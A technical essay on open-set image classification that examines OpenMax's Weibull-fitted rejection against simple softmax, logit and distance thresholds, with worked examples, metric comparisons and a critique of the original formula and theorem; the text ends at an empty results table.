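# Weibull-fitted rejection of unknown classes: how much its settings matter and whether it beats simple thresholds

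## Background: rejecting unknown classes and measuring how well it is done

An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples and assigns every new image to one of them, but in practice some images will show things that are not on the list. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier for the ten handwritten digits, which will label a letter as one of the digits. In open-set recognition, the system has to classify inputs from the known classes and reject inputs from classes absent in training.

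Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) formally define the closed-set and open-set settings in *Open-Set Recognition*. In the closed-set setting, every test image belongs to the set C of known classes, and the model returns a probability for each class in C. In the open-set setting, a test image may also come from a set U of unseen classes, so the model must also return a score for whether the image belongs to any class in C. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that outputs the predicted class if the score is at least a threshold θ, and "unknown" otherwise. They add that most methods applied after training leave the network's predicted class unchanged. Such methods can therefore differ only in which inputs they reject.

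In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) treat open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as nearly the same problem when there are several known classes, because the two overlap so heavily. Vaze and his co-authors distinguish them, saying that out-of-distribution detection covers any shift in the data, including low-level changes in how images look, while open-set recognition concerns only new classes.

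Some methods also train on examples that they should learn to reject. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) call the classes of these examples "negative classes" because they find the older term "known unknowns" more confusing than helpful. Unknown classes, by contrast, appear only at test time.

### Softmax and three simple scores

The last layer of a classifier turns its internal description of an image, a vector of features, into one raw number per known class. These numbers are the logits. Softmax then converts the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities:

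y_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The K probabilities always sum to 1, and the formula has no term for anything outside the K classes. One of the known classes therefore gets the highest probability even when the image shows none of them.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest probability a network assigns to any known class. If an unknown input spread its probability evenly over the known classes, its MSP would be low and a threshold would reject it. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) tested this in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* with a small network that had learned the ten digits. They gave it characters from the Devanagari script, and most received a high softmax probability for some digit. They credit Matan and colleagues with noticing in 1990 that softmax can give a class a high score even when its logit is weak.

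The maximum logit score (MLS) is the largest logit before softmax. A small example with three known classes shows where it differs from a softmax-based score.

| Image | Logits | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 9, 8 | 0.936 | 12 |
| B | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 4 |
| C | 12, 12, 8 | 0.495 | 12 |

Image B's logits are each 8 lower than image A's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two images get identical probabilities and no threshold on the MSP can separate them. An MLS threshold of 8 accepts A and rejects B. For image C, the network responds strongly to two classes. The MLS does not distinguish this from the clear case of image A, but the MSP drops by almost half.

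The level of the logits is worth keeping only if it differs between known and unknown inputs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit network in the ordinary way, and its feature vectors had a mean length of about 95 for known inputs and 32 for unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues tracked feature length during training on six classes of small natural images and found that it grew much more for the known classes than for the unknown. Softmax compresses these differences into a narrow range of MSP values just below 1, so their statement that it cancels this information is slightly too strong. In a last layer without a constant term, doubling the length of a feature vector doubles every logit. Doubling logits of 4, 1, 0 to 8, 2, 0 raises the MSP from 0.936 to 0.997, and doubling them again raises it to 0.99999.

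A distance threshold usually works one step earlier, on the features. The simplest version averages the feature vectors of each class's training examples and rejects an input that lies too far from the nearest class mean. Another version uses the distance to the nearest individual training examples. The distance can be Euclidean, cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of length, or Mahalanobis, which accounts for how widely the training features scatter in each direction. *Open Horizons* (2025) evaluates a Mahalanobis score and a nearest-neighbour score alongside the MSP.

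All three rules need a threshold, and Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, regard setting it as the critical part of any such scheme, since only the known classes can guide the choice. Distances add a further difficulty because a single limit treats compact and scattered classes alike. Setting a suitable limit for each class requires knowing how far from the mean its members can lie, and members that far out are by definition rare in the training data.

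### Extreme value theory and the Weibull distribution

The few largest distances from a class mean to that class's training examples form the upper tail of the distances. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such values. Its central result resembles the central limit theorem, which says that averages tend towards a normal distribution for a wide range of starting distributions. Let M be the largest of n independent draws from a distribution F. As Mahdavi and Carvalho state the theorem, if the distribution of M, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as n grows, and that shape is not a single point, then it belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. So few shapes are possible because M stays below x only if every draw does, which has probability F(x)^n. For large n this is practically zero wherever F(x) is clearly below 1, so only the behaviour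 of F near its upper end affects the limit.

A Weibull distribution can describe how far the largest of many values falls below a finite upper limit. Suppose n numbers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The chance that the largest is below 1 − x/n is (1 − x/n)^n, which tends to exp(−x) as n grows. With 100 numbers and x = 3, the exact value is 0.048 and the limit is 0.050. The gap between the largest number and 1, multiplied by n, therefore approaches the distribution 1 − exp(−x), the simplest Weibull. The general form is F(x) = 1 − exp(−((x − t)/s)^k) for x above t, where the location t marks where the distribution starts, the scale s stretches it, and the shape k governs how it rises from 0 to 1. OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016, fits a Weibull curve to the largest training distances of each class and uses it to judge how unusual a new distance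 is.

### Measuring rejection

At any threshold θ, a metric has to account for both unknown and known inputs. The false positive rate is the share of unknown inputs whose score reaches θ, so that the system accepts them as members of a known class. In *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019), a high false positive rate means that the system often mistakes an unknown disease for a known one. Performance on known inputs can be measured in two ways. The true positive rate is the share of known inputs that the system accepts, and the correct classification rate is the share that it both accepts and labels correctly.

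The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all values of θ, and the AUROC is the area under it. The AUROC equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It does not depend on the label that the classifier assigns.

Dhamija and colleagues adapted a curve from face recognition to account for whether the predicted label is correct. Their open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots the correct classification rate against the false positive rate. At the right-hand end, where the system rejects nothing, the curve's height is the ordinary accuracy on the known classes. Most applications can tolerate few false positives, so the left-hand end usually matters most, and Bisgin and colleagues use a logarithmic horizontal axis for that reason. Both curves depend only on how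 a method ranks the inputs. Transforming the scores without changing their order leaves both curves the same, so logits and probabilities can be compared fairly.

The two metrics can still disagree about which method is better. Suppose there are ten known and ten unknown inputs, and both methods label all the known ones correctly.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from highest to lowest score | 1 unknown, 10 known, 9 unknown | 6 known, 5 unknown, 4 known, 5 unknown |
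| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Correct classification rate, no unknown accepted | 0% | 60% |
| Correct classification rate, one unknown accepted | 100% | 60% |

Method 1 has the better AUROC, but it is useless to anyone who can accept no false positives, because one unknown input scores higher than every known one. If the threshold is low enough to accept that one input, method 1 performs far better than the other method. If the classifier behind method 1 mislabelled four of the ten known inputs, its AUROC would stay at 0.90, but its correct classification rate with one unknown accepted would fall from 100% to 60%.

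Researchers often summarize the OSCR curve by the area under it. *GHOST* (2025) reports this area but warns that, like AUROC, it pools all thresholds, although a working system runs at only one. Bisgin and colleagues do not compute the area because some methods give the maximum score of 1 to many inputs, including unknown ones. No threshold then reaches a low false positive rate, so the curve stops before the left edge, and areas over ranges of different widths are not comparable. For tuning, they instead add up the correct classification rates at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, counting zero for any false positive rate that a method cannot reach.

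Papers still differ in which measures they report. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports AUROC, the area under the OSCR curve and the correct classification rate at a false positive rate of 5%. Van den Bergh and colleagues rely mainly on the area under the OSCR curve and on operational open-set accuracy, which weights known and unknown inputs equally at one chosen threshold.

The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). For each class, precision is the share of inputs assigned to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's inputs that the system assigns to it. The open-set version averages the F-measure over the K known classes and an extra class for "unknown". Palechor and colleagues object that researchers commonly give each class its own threshold, so one input can count as both a known class and unknown, and often pick those thresholds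 on the test data. They also note that the average weights all classes equally, though accepting an unknown input may be a worse error than confusing two known classes.

Another drawback of precision is that it depends on the mix of known and unknown inputs in the test set. Suppose a method accepts 90 of 100 known inputs and 10% of the unknown ones. If the test set has 100 unknown inputs, 90% of the inputs it accepts are known. If it has 1,000, only 47% are, even though the method's acceptance rates are the same.

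### Near and far unknown classes

A score also depends on which unknown classes the tester chose, so Palechor and colleagues built three test protocols from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, the known classes are 116 dog breeds and the unknown classes are 166 non-animal classes. In the second, the known classes are 30 breeds of hunting dog and the unknown classes are other four-legged animals, which share fur and general build with dogs. The third draws known and unknown classes from the same mixture of animals, plants and objects. The researchers expected ordinary out-of-distribution detectors to cope with the first protocol and fail on the third. The protocols measure the distance between classes using WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree of meanings, but a network may not represent two classes similarly just because they are close in meaning.

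Vaze and colleagues made a similar division into "easy" and "hard" unknowns. For ImageNet they also used distance in a tree of meanings. For bird photographs they used labelled features such as bill shape and breast colour, so a hard unknown is a species that shares many features with a known one. Older benchmarks offered little control over how similar the unknown classes were to the known ones. One of them trains a network on vehicles such as aeroplanes and trucks and then tests it on bees and porcupines. A method that does well there may be reacting to low-level differences between the pictures without having learned where the known classes end. The similarity of the unknown classes matters more than their number. On ImageNet, AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower for the hard unknowns than for the easy ones, but it fell by only about 0.6 points when the number of randomly chosen unknown classes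 rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

Bisgin and colleagues find that Weibull recalibration can improve rejection, especially when the unknown classes are unlike the known ones. They also argue that comparing methods by AUROC leads to wrong conclusions about which is best. Vaze and colleagues argue that a well-trained classifier that uses its largest logit as the score matches or beats more elaborate methods, in which case a Weibull fit would add little.

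## How OpenMax turns distances into a rejection score, and what the Weibull fit can change

OpenMax replaces the softmax layer of a trained network without changing the network's weights. Bendale and Boult (2015) describe it in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* as two algorithms. The first runs once over the training data and produces a mean and a Weibull curve for each known class. The second runs on each test image and uses those means and curves to lower the largest logits and compute a score for "unknown".

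### From training examples to one curve per class

For each class, the training algorithm keeps the images that the network classifies correctly and records their activation vectors. In Bendale and Boult's experiments, an activation vector is the full list of 1,000 logits from AlexNet, a classifier for 1,000 ImageNet classes. The algorithm averages the class's vectors to get its mean activation vector, computes each vector's distance from that mean, and fits a Weibull distribution to the η largest distances.

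In the notes that accompany their code, Bendale and Boult describe one class with 1,300 training images, of which the network classified 1,224 correctly. The fit uses the 20 of these that lie farthest from the mean. The other 98% of the correct examples affect the curve only by helping to set the mean. The fit gives each class a location t, a scale s and a shape k (τ, λ and κ in the original notation). Bendale and Boult do the fitting with libMR, a library they distribute with their code, and they warn that its fits differ slightly from those of other packages such as MATLAB's. Two implementations of OpenMax may therefore produce different curves from the same distances.

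OpenMax deliberately uses the whole vector of logits, not only the logit of the class in question. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, while the logit for a baseball stays low. The mean activation vector records this pattern. A meaningless image constructed to drive up the hammerhead logit will probably not reproduce the pattern across the other 999 classes, so it can have a very high hammerhead logit and still lie far from the hammerhead mean.

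### From distances to revised logits

For a test image, sort the logits so that z_1 is the largest and z_K the smallest. For each of the α highest-scoring classes, OpenMax computes the distance d_i from the image's activation vector to that class's mean. It then looks up the height of the class's Weibull curve at that distance:

F_i(d_i) = 1 − exp(−((d_i − t_i)/s_i)^k_i)

This is the outlier probability, which is 0 for distances up to t_i. OpenMax multiplies each of the α logits by a factor

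w_i = 1 − r_i F_i(d_i), with r_i = (α + 1 − i)/α

and leaves the remaining logits as they are. The rank weight r_i is 1 for the top class and falls in equal steps to 1/α. Bendale and Boult include it because they expect the outlier probability to mean something only for the few highest-ranked classes.

OpenMax sums the amounts it removed from the known classes' logits, (1 − w_i) z_i for each of the α classes, and uses the total as the logit for "unknown". The sum of all the logits therefore stays the same. A softmax over the K revised logits and this new one gives K + 1 probabilities. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

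Bendale and Boult keep ε, a threshold on the probability, because distance does not catch every unknown image. An unfamiliar species of shark may produce a vector close to the mean of a known shark, but with weaker logits overall. They regard such an image as more uncertain than distant, and the threshold can still reject it.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has three known classes and α = 3. An image has logits 6, 4 and 1, so its maximum softmax probability is 0.88. The image lies far from the mean of its top class, at a moderate distance from the mean of the second, and close to the mean of the third.

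| | Logit | Outlier probability | Rank weight | Factor w | Revised logit | Removed | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 5.40 | 0.002 |
| Class 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.016 |
| Class 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Unknown | | | | | 6.77 | | 0.979 |

"Unknown" wins with a probability of about 0.98. Almost all of its score comes from class 1, which had a large logit to lose.

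If the image were closer to the mean of class 1, so that the outlier probability for that class dropped from 0.9 to 0.2 and everything else stayed the same, class 1 would keep a logit of 4.8 and "unknown" would get only 2.57. Class 1 would then have the highest probability, at 0.80, slightly below the 0.88 from plain softmax.

OpenMax can also make the network more confident. A typical image of class 1 is near its own class mean and may be far from the other two, which would give outlier probabilities of 0, 1 and 1. The revised logits are then 6, 1.33 and 0.67, "unknown" gets 3, and the probability of class 1 rises from 0.88 to 0.94. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject the image under softmax but accept it under OpenMax. This is an exception to Bendale and Boult's claim that, at a fixed threshold, OpenMax will reject more inputs than softmax if those inputs have even a small chance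 of being unknown. In one of their own illustrations, the network mistakes a picture of rocks for a baseball, and the probability of "baseball" rises from 0.15 under softmax to 0.17 under OpenMax.

### The error in the printed formula

The factor w given above is not the one in the original algorithm. Bendale and Boult write in their text that they use the Weibull CDF, the function F that rises from 0 to 1. The corresponding line of their algorithm, however, has

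w_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) exp(−(…)^k_i)

The exponential on its own is 1 − F, which falls as the distance grows. Implementing this line literally would take the most from the logits of images close to a class mean and almost nothing from those of distant images. The line also subtracts the location t from the input x and omits the class mean, although the text describes the distance between the input and the class mean. Bendale and Boult left the line unchanged when they published the work at CVPR in 2016.

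They make a related slip in their proof that OpenMax limits how far the accepted region extends. They write that the CDF rises with distance "and hence" that 1 − w falls. This holds for the printed line, but under the CDF form 1 − w rises.

The rank weight in the printed line, (α − i)/α, is a separate problem. It gives the last of the α classes a weight of 0, so a method that is supposed to revise α classes revises only α − 1. With α = 1 it revises none, and "unknown" always has a score of 0. In *OpenNet*, Hassen and Chan wrote a version of OpenMax that calls the original libMR library and computes one minus the product of the Weibull score and (α + 1 − i)/α, the form used in the worked example. Their code agrees with the description in Bendale and Boult's text on both points.

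Running the same two images through three versions of the formula shows how much each change matters. The images differ only in the outlier probability for class 1.

| Version of the factor w | Distant image (0.9) | Closer image (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| CDF, rank weight (α + 1 − i)/α | unknown, 0.98 | class 1, 0.80 |
| CDF, rank weight (α − i)/α | unknown, 0.63 | class 1, 0.84 |
| As printed | class 1, 0.89 | unknown, 0.50 |

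The printed line accepts the distant image and rejects the closer one. A mistake that large would be hard to miss in an experiment, so it probably didn't produce the published results. Differences in the rank weight are harder to notice. With three classes, switching from one reading of the weight to the other moves the probability of "unknown" from 0.98 to 0.63, yet researchers using either reading could believe they had implemented OpenMax. At α = 10, which Bendale and Boult recommend, the top class has a weight of 1 in one reading and 0.9 in the other, so the difference is smaller.

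Hassen and Chan's code also sets the revised logit of every class outside the top α to 0, whereas Bendale and Boult's original algorithm leaves it unchanged. A class with a logit of −5 therefore contributes 1 to the softmax denominator instead of exp(−5) ≈ 0.007. With many classes outside the top α, this lowers all the reported probabilities, which affects any rule that compares them with a fixed threshold.

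### Within one class, the fit changes nothing

Suppose that a system used only the outlier probability of the top class and rejected an image whenever F(d) exceeded some limit δ between 0 and 1. The curve F rises steadily beyond t, so the condition F(d) > δ holds exactly when

d > t + s (−ln(1 − δ))^(1/k)

The right-hand side is a fixed distance for each class. For images that the network assigns to the same class, thresholding the Weibull probability therefore gives the same decisions as thresholding the distance. Each δ corresponds to one distance limit, and each limit beyond t corresponds to one δ. Changing the tail size moves t, s and k, which changes the distance limit for a given δ, but it cannot reverse the ranking of a nearer and a farther image. Apart from ties, the ROC and OSCR curves for that class therefore stay the same.

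The fitted curve may still be useful within a class for reading δ as a probability and choosing a threshold without examples of unknown inputs. Bendale and Boult considered such a rule, such as one that gives 90% of the training data an outlier probability near zero. They decided against it because a suitable limit depends on classes nobody has seen, and they blended the outlier probability into the logits instead.

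The fit can therefore change the ranking of images only by rescaling one class's distances relative to another's or by determining how distance combines with the logits.

### Between classes, the fit acts mainly as a change of scale

Suppose the Weibull fits for two classes both have location 0 and shape 4, but the scale is 1 for the compact class and 2 for the scattered class. An image at distance 1.2 from the mean of its top class has an outlier probability of 0.87 if that class is the compact one and 0.12 if it is the scattered one. A limit of δ = 0.5 on the outlier probability is equivalent to a distance limit of 0.91 for the compact class and 1.82 for the scattered class.

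Bendale and Boult say they fit a separate curve to each class because classes differ in this way. In earlier work they used one distance limit for all classes, after a training step that made the features comparable, but logits do not have that uniformity.

A much simpler calculation also removes the difference in scale. It divides each test distance by a quantile of the class's training distances, such as the distance that 95% of its training examples stay within. If this quantile is 1 for the compact class and 2 for the scattered one, the image at distance 1.2 gets a ratio of 1.2 in the compact class and 0.6 in the scattered one. When the classes have the same shape and a location of 0, each quantile of the fitted curve is proportional to the scale s, so dividing by it orders all images, across both classes, exactly as the Weibull probability does.

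The Weibull fit can help only if the classes' curves differ in more than scale. For example, two classes' curves could both start at 0 and reach 0.5 at a distance of 1, but have different shape parameters, 2 for one and 8 for the other.

| Distance | Outlier probability, shape 2 | Outlier probability, shape 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Dividing each distance by the median of its class's Weibull curve gives all classes the same score at any given scaled distance. The Weibull curves instead give a scaled distance of 1.2 a much higher rejection score in the class with the sharp edge, and a scaled distance of 0.8 a lower one. This could well be an improvement if the edges of the classes really differ this much in the training data. However, the shape is estimated from the same few extreme distances as the scale, and an error in it changes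 the ranking just as a real difference would.

Another alternative is to compute the share of a class's training distances that are smaller than the test distance. This reflects the shape of the distribution without fitting a curve, but it gives the same value of 1 to everything beyond the farthest training example. A fitted curve can still distinguish between distances past that point, which is the usual reason for using extreme value theory. The ratio of the test distance to a quantile of the training distances can too, without assuming anything about the form of the tail.

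OpenMax differs from the MSP in using distances, putting the distances of different classes on a common scale and fitting a tail, so a better result could come from any of these. To isolate the fit, an ablation can keep the same layer, distance, α and rank weights but replace F_i with a fixed increasing function of the distance divided by a class quantile, such as a Weibull curve with one preset shape for all classes. If this version performs as well as OpenMax, fitting the tail has contributed nothing beyond a change of scale. A plain threshold on the ratio of distance to quantile would also show whether the logits are needed.

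### How distance and logits combine

The outlier probability of the top class does not settle the decision in OpenMax, because "unknown" also collects what the lower-ranked classes lose. Call that amount R. When the top logit is positive, "unknown" beats the top class if

F_1 > 1/2 − R/(2 z_1)

In the worked example, the second and third classes lose a total of 1.37, so "unknown" scores higher than class 1 once the outlier probability exceeds 0.39. If those two classes lost nothing, the outlier probability would have to exceed 0.5.

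"Unknown" must also beat the other known classes. With the logits still at 6, 4 and 1, and the outlier probabilities of classes 2 and 3 at 0, OpenMax predicts class 1 if that class's outlier probability is below one third, class 2 if it is between one third and two thirds, and "unknown" if it is above two thirds. At 0.5, for example, the revised logits are 3, 4 and 1, "unknown" has 3, and class 2 gets a probability of 0.56. OpenMax can therefore switch the prediction from one known class to another, whereas van den Bergh and colleagues state that most methods applied after training keep the network's predicted class. Such a switch may correct a mistake or introduce one, so it directly affects the correct classification rate.

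If class 1 has location 0, scale 1 and shape 4, the image becomes "unknown" at a distance of 0.84 in the first of these cases and 1.02 in the second. The difference comes from the logits and distances of the other classes, so the boundary of a class in OpenMax is not at a fixed distance, even though its Weibull curve is fixed.

With a larger α, the lower-ranked classes can outweigh the top class. Suppose α is 10, the top logit is 6 and the nine other logits are 3. If the image sits exactly on the mean of its top class but has an outlier probability of 1 for the other nine, OpenMax moves a total of 13.5 from those nine logits to the unknown class. This exceeds the top logit of 6, so OpenMax rejects the image. Negative logits complicate the sum, since multiplying one by a factor below 1 raises it.

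The extra term in the softmax has an effect even without a Weibull curve. If all the outlier probabilities are 0, "unknown" has a score of 0 and adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. The earlier images with logits 12, 9, 8 and 4, 1, 0 both have an MSP of 0.936. With the extra 1, the probability of the top class stays at 0.936 for the image with larger logits and drops to 0.920 for the other. A softmax with an extra logit fixed at zero is therefore another simple control. It retains some of the information that the MSP discards, and any gain from it does not come from the tail fit.

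The choice of OpenMax score also matters. Bendale and Boult vary the threshold on the highest probability. Hassen and Chan's code uses the probability of "unknown" as its decision score, and pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, part of a library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, also bases its outlier score on that probability. The two scores can rank images differently. An image with logits 6, 6 and 1 that lies close to all three class means gets a top probability of 0.50 and a probability of 0.001 for "unknown". The closer image from the worked example gets 0.80 and 0.09. A threshold on the top probability would therefore reject the first image before the second, while a threshold on the probability of "unknown" would reject the second before the first.

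### Flat stretches and ties

A Weibull curve is nearly flat at both ends, where even large differences in distance have almost no effect. The following values are for a top class with location 0, scale 1 and shape 4, and a logit of 6.

| Distance | Outlier probability | Removed from the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 2.89 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.994 | 5.96 |
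| 2.5 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 25 | 1 | 6.00 |

Most of the change happens between distances of 0.6 and 1.2. Increasing the distance from 1.5 to 25 lowers the logit by only another 0.04, so a small difference in logits can outweigh a more than sixteenfold difference in distance.

The curve never quite reaches 1 mathematically, but a computer rounds it to 1 at large distances. In standard double precision, 1 − exp(−x) becomes exactly 1 once x exceeds about 37.4. This happens at 2.47 times the scale for shape 4 and at 1.44 times for shape 10. All distances beyond that point have the same outlier probability, so no later step can recover their order. Single precision, which many neural-network programs use, reaches the limit sooner, at 2.04 times the scale for shape 4.

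The location t causes ties in outlier probability at small distances. If the fit places t at the smallest distance in the tail, every distance below it gets an outlier probability of exactly 0. In the class with 1,224 correctly classified images and a tail of 20, the other 1,204 images would all get 0. An unknown image with a distance below t would also get 0, even if its distance were larger than nearly all of theirs.

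Such ties can distort a comparison with the plain distance. Suppose that all known inputs and 40% of the unknown ones have an outlier probability of 0, and the other unknown inputs have 1. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.80. On the same inputs, the plain distance could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00, depending on how the known and unknown inputs below t are ordered. A threshold on the outlier probability also has to accept or reject the 40% together, so the OSCR curve would stop at a false positive rate of 40%. Bisgin and colleagues avoided the area under the curve because of this problem.

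The full OpenMax score has fewer exact ties because the logits still vary where the curves are flat. It ranks images close to their class mean much as a softmax-based score would. Among very distant images the effect of the logits is reversed, and OpenMax rejects an image more firmly when the network is confident about it. With all three outlier probabilities at 1, logits of 6, 4 and 1 give "unknown" a probability of 0.999, but logits of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 give it only 0.55. This helps with images built to produce a high logit. In one of Bendale and Boult's illustrations, a fooling image's probability of being a baseball falls from 1.0 to 0.00. Unknown images that barely activate any class would already have a low maximum logit score, whereas OpenMax gives "unknown" a narrower lead for them.

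## The case for Weibull recalibration

The argument for OpenMax starts with the claim that softmax can be confident about inputs far from all training data. It then moves to using distance, to giving each class its own scale, and finally to fitting a Weibull curve for each class. Each step needs its own support, because someone could accept a distance threshold and still see no need for a Weibull fit.

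### Softmax can be confident far from the training data

With two known classes, a softmax threshold of 0.9 accepts an input as class 1 whenever the first logit exceeds the second by about 2.2. The threshold sets no upper limit on this gap, so logits of 5 and 1 pass, and so do logits of 500 and 1, even if no training image produced logits like the second pair. Bendale and Boult point out that, for any number of classes, raising the largest logit always raises the probability of its class, and a big enough rise outweighs large changes in the other logits.

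Their evidence that this matters is a set of fooling images, which Nguyen and colleagues made with an evolutionary algorithm or by adjusting pixels along the network's gradient. People cannot recognise the labelled object in these images, yet the network assigns the label with near-total confidence. The images show that a network can give high confidence to inputs far from anything in its training data, and that a search can find such inputs. They are weaker evidence about ordinary photographs of unknown objects, because the search selected images for high confidence.

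### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, had described the same weakness in support vector machines, which separate classes with a plane. A plane that separates dogs from birds and frogs puts everything on its far side into "dog", including a raccoon, however far it lies from any dog in the training set. They proposed measuring the problem as open space risk:

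R_O = (volume of open space labelled as the class) / (total volume labelled as the class)

Open space is the region far from known training examples. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, define it as a large ball around all the data minus a small ball of radius r around each training example. With a single training example in a plane and r = 1, a classifier that accepts everything within distance 2 has an open space risk R_O of 0.75, because three quarters of the disc it accepts is open space. Accepting only points within distance 1 reduces the risk to 0. On this view, a good recogniser minimises R_O + λR_E, where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets its weight.

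The ratio measures volume without weighting each region by how likely an unknown input is to fall there. Scheirer and colleagues chose volume because they had no grounds for treating one part of open space as more likely than another. They acknowledge that their definition includes no loss function, class densities or prior probabilities, and that other definitions are possible.

### Distance limits the accepted region

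A compact abating probability, a score that falls as an input moves away from the known data, can confine the accepted region. In their 2014 paper, Bendale and Boult prove that a sum of these scores with non-negative weights has a threshold that limits open space risk to any chosen level, including zero. Each score has a threshold that confines it to a bounded region without open space, and the union of a finite number of bounded regions is also bounded. A second theorem extends the result to linearly transformed features.

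A softmax over distances does not show whether a point is far from every class. If two class means lie at 0 and 1 on a line and softmax is applied to minus half the squared distances, a point at 20 gets a probability above 0.99999 for the class at 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the squared distances, not on how large they are.

Bendale and Boult's own method in that paper, Nearest Non-Outlier, rejects an input that lies farther than a limit τ from every class mean. In tests on ImageNet with hand-designed image features, it did much better on unknown classes than a softmax threshold over the same kind of distances, which hardly improved on rejecting nothing. Changing τ by 20% made little difference. These results are good evidence for using distance, but the method does not use a Weibull distribution.

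A single τ would not suit the less uniform logits of a deep network, so Bendale and Boult gave each class its own Weibull curve in OpenMax. A quantile computed for each class could also set its scale. The strongest reason to fit a curve instead is that the decision falls at the edge of a class, where training examples are scarce and theory can make up for some of the missing data. Boult's group has not always used the Weibull form. He also co-authored *GHOST*, the "Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique".

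### What the theorem guarantees

Bendale and Boult state as a theorem that a deep network with OpenMax in place of softmax is an open-set recognition function. In their proof, the Weibull probability rises with distance and OpenMax combines these probabilities monotonically, so the two theorems from the 2014 paper imply that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" manages open space risk, measured in the space of activation vectors.

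The proof has a gap, because the 2014 result requires non-negative weights and OpenMax uses the logits as weights. Take an input with logits 3, −4 and −5 that lies so far from all three class means that every outlier probability is 1. With α = 3, the revised logits are 0, −1.33 and −3.33, and the logit for "unknown" is 3 − 2.67 − 1.67 = −1.33. Class 1 then has the highest probability, 0.64. Multiplying the original logits by ten moves the input much farther from the class means but raises the probability of class 1 above 0.99999. OpenMax therefore accepts inputs at any distance in this direction, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

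Adding 2 to each of the original logits gives 5, −2 and −3. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but OpenMax now gives "unknown" a probability of 0.90. Whenever the logits average zero, as these do, the total for "unknown" cannot be negative at large distances, because the α largest logits have a non-negative average and the largest of them get the most weight. Ordinary softmax training tends to keep the average logit near zero, so this sensitivity to a constant shift probably did little harm in Bendale and Boult's experiments. Subtracting the mean logit before applying OpenMax would be a simple precaution in other networks.

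Even where the bound holds, it does not translate into an error rate, because the false positive rate depends on what share of unknown inputs falls inside the accepted region. A rule with zero open space risk could accept 30% of unknown inputs because they resemble known classes, while a softmax threshold with an unbounded region could accept only 10%. Volume can also mislead in a space of 1,000 logits. If a classifier accepts a ball of radius 1.01r around one training example, more than 99.99% of the accepted volume is open space, although the shell beyond r may contain hardly any real inputs.

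The theorem guarantees only that a suitable threshold exists. Bendale and Boult warn that, at the threshold with zero risk, a classifier may have little or no ability to generalise. A classifier could achieve zero risk by rejecting every image that is not almost identical to a training example. Since the bound applies to activation vectors, it does not limit how varied the accepted images are. The 2014 theorem about transformed features covers linear transformations, but the mapping from pixels to logits is highly nonlinear.

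Later work by Boult's laboratory gives the theorem even less weight. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, argue that images have a limited range of pixel values, so a deep network can produce only a limited range of features, and any classifier can bound its open space risk by rejecting features outside that range. They add that overlap between the features of known and unknown classes is at least as big a problem as features that lie far away. In contrast, *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (2019) includes a proof that standard activation functions have unbounded risk, but the proof lets the function's input grow without limit, and the paper concedes that the risk might be bounded in practice.

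Bendale and Boult anticipated the objection. They grant that activations may be bounded in theory but reply that softmax still fails on fooling images. The reply is reasonable, because a bound far outside the training data is useless. It also means that the case for OpenMax depends on how tightly the method encloses real classes, which only experiments can determine.

### The 2016 experiment

Bendale and Boult used a pretrained AlexNet whose highest-ranked label is correct for 57.1% of ImageNet validation images. Their 80,000 test images consisted of 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 images from 360 categories that ImageNet's organisers dropped between 2010 and 2012, and 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each known class. The network processed ten crops of each image. OpenMax used a separate mean and Weibull curve for every class and crop, 10,000 curves in all, and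 averaged the resulting probabilities over the crops.

OpenMax classified 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the network without rejection, a gain of 12.3 points. The totals below are approximate and assume that the base network was right on 57.1% of the validation images and necessarily wrong on all the others.

| Method | Correct out of 80,000 | Share |
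|---|---|---|
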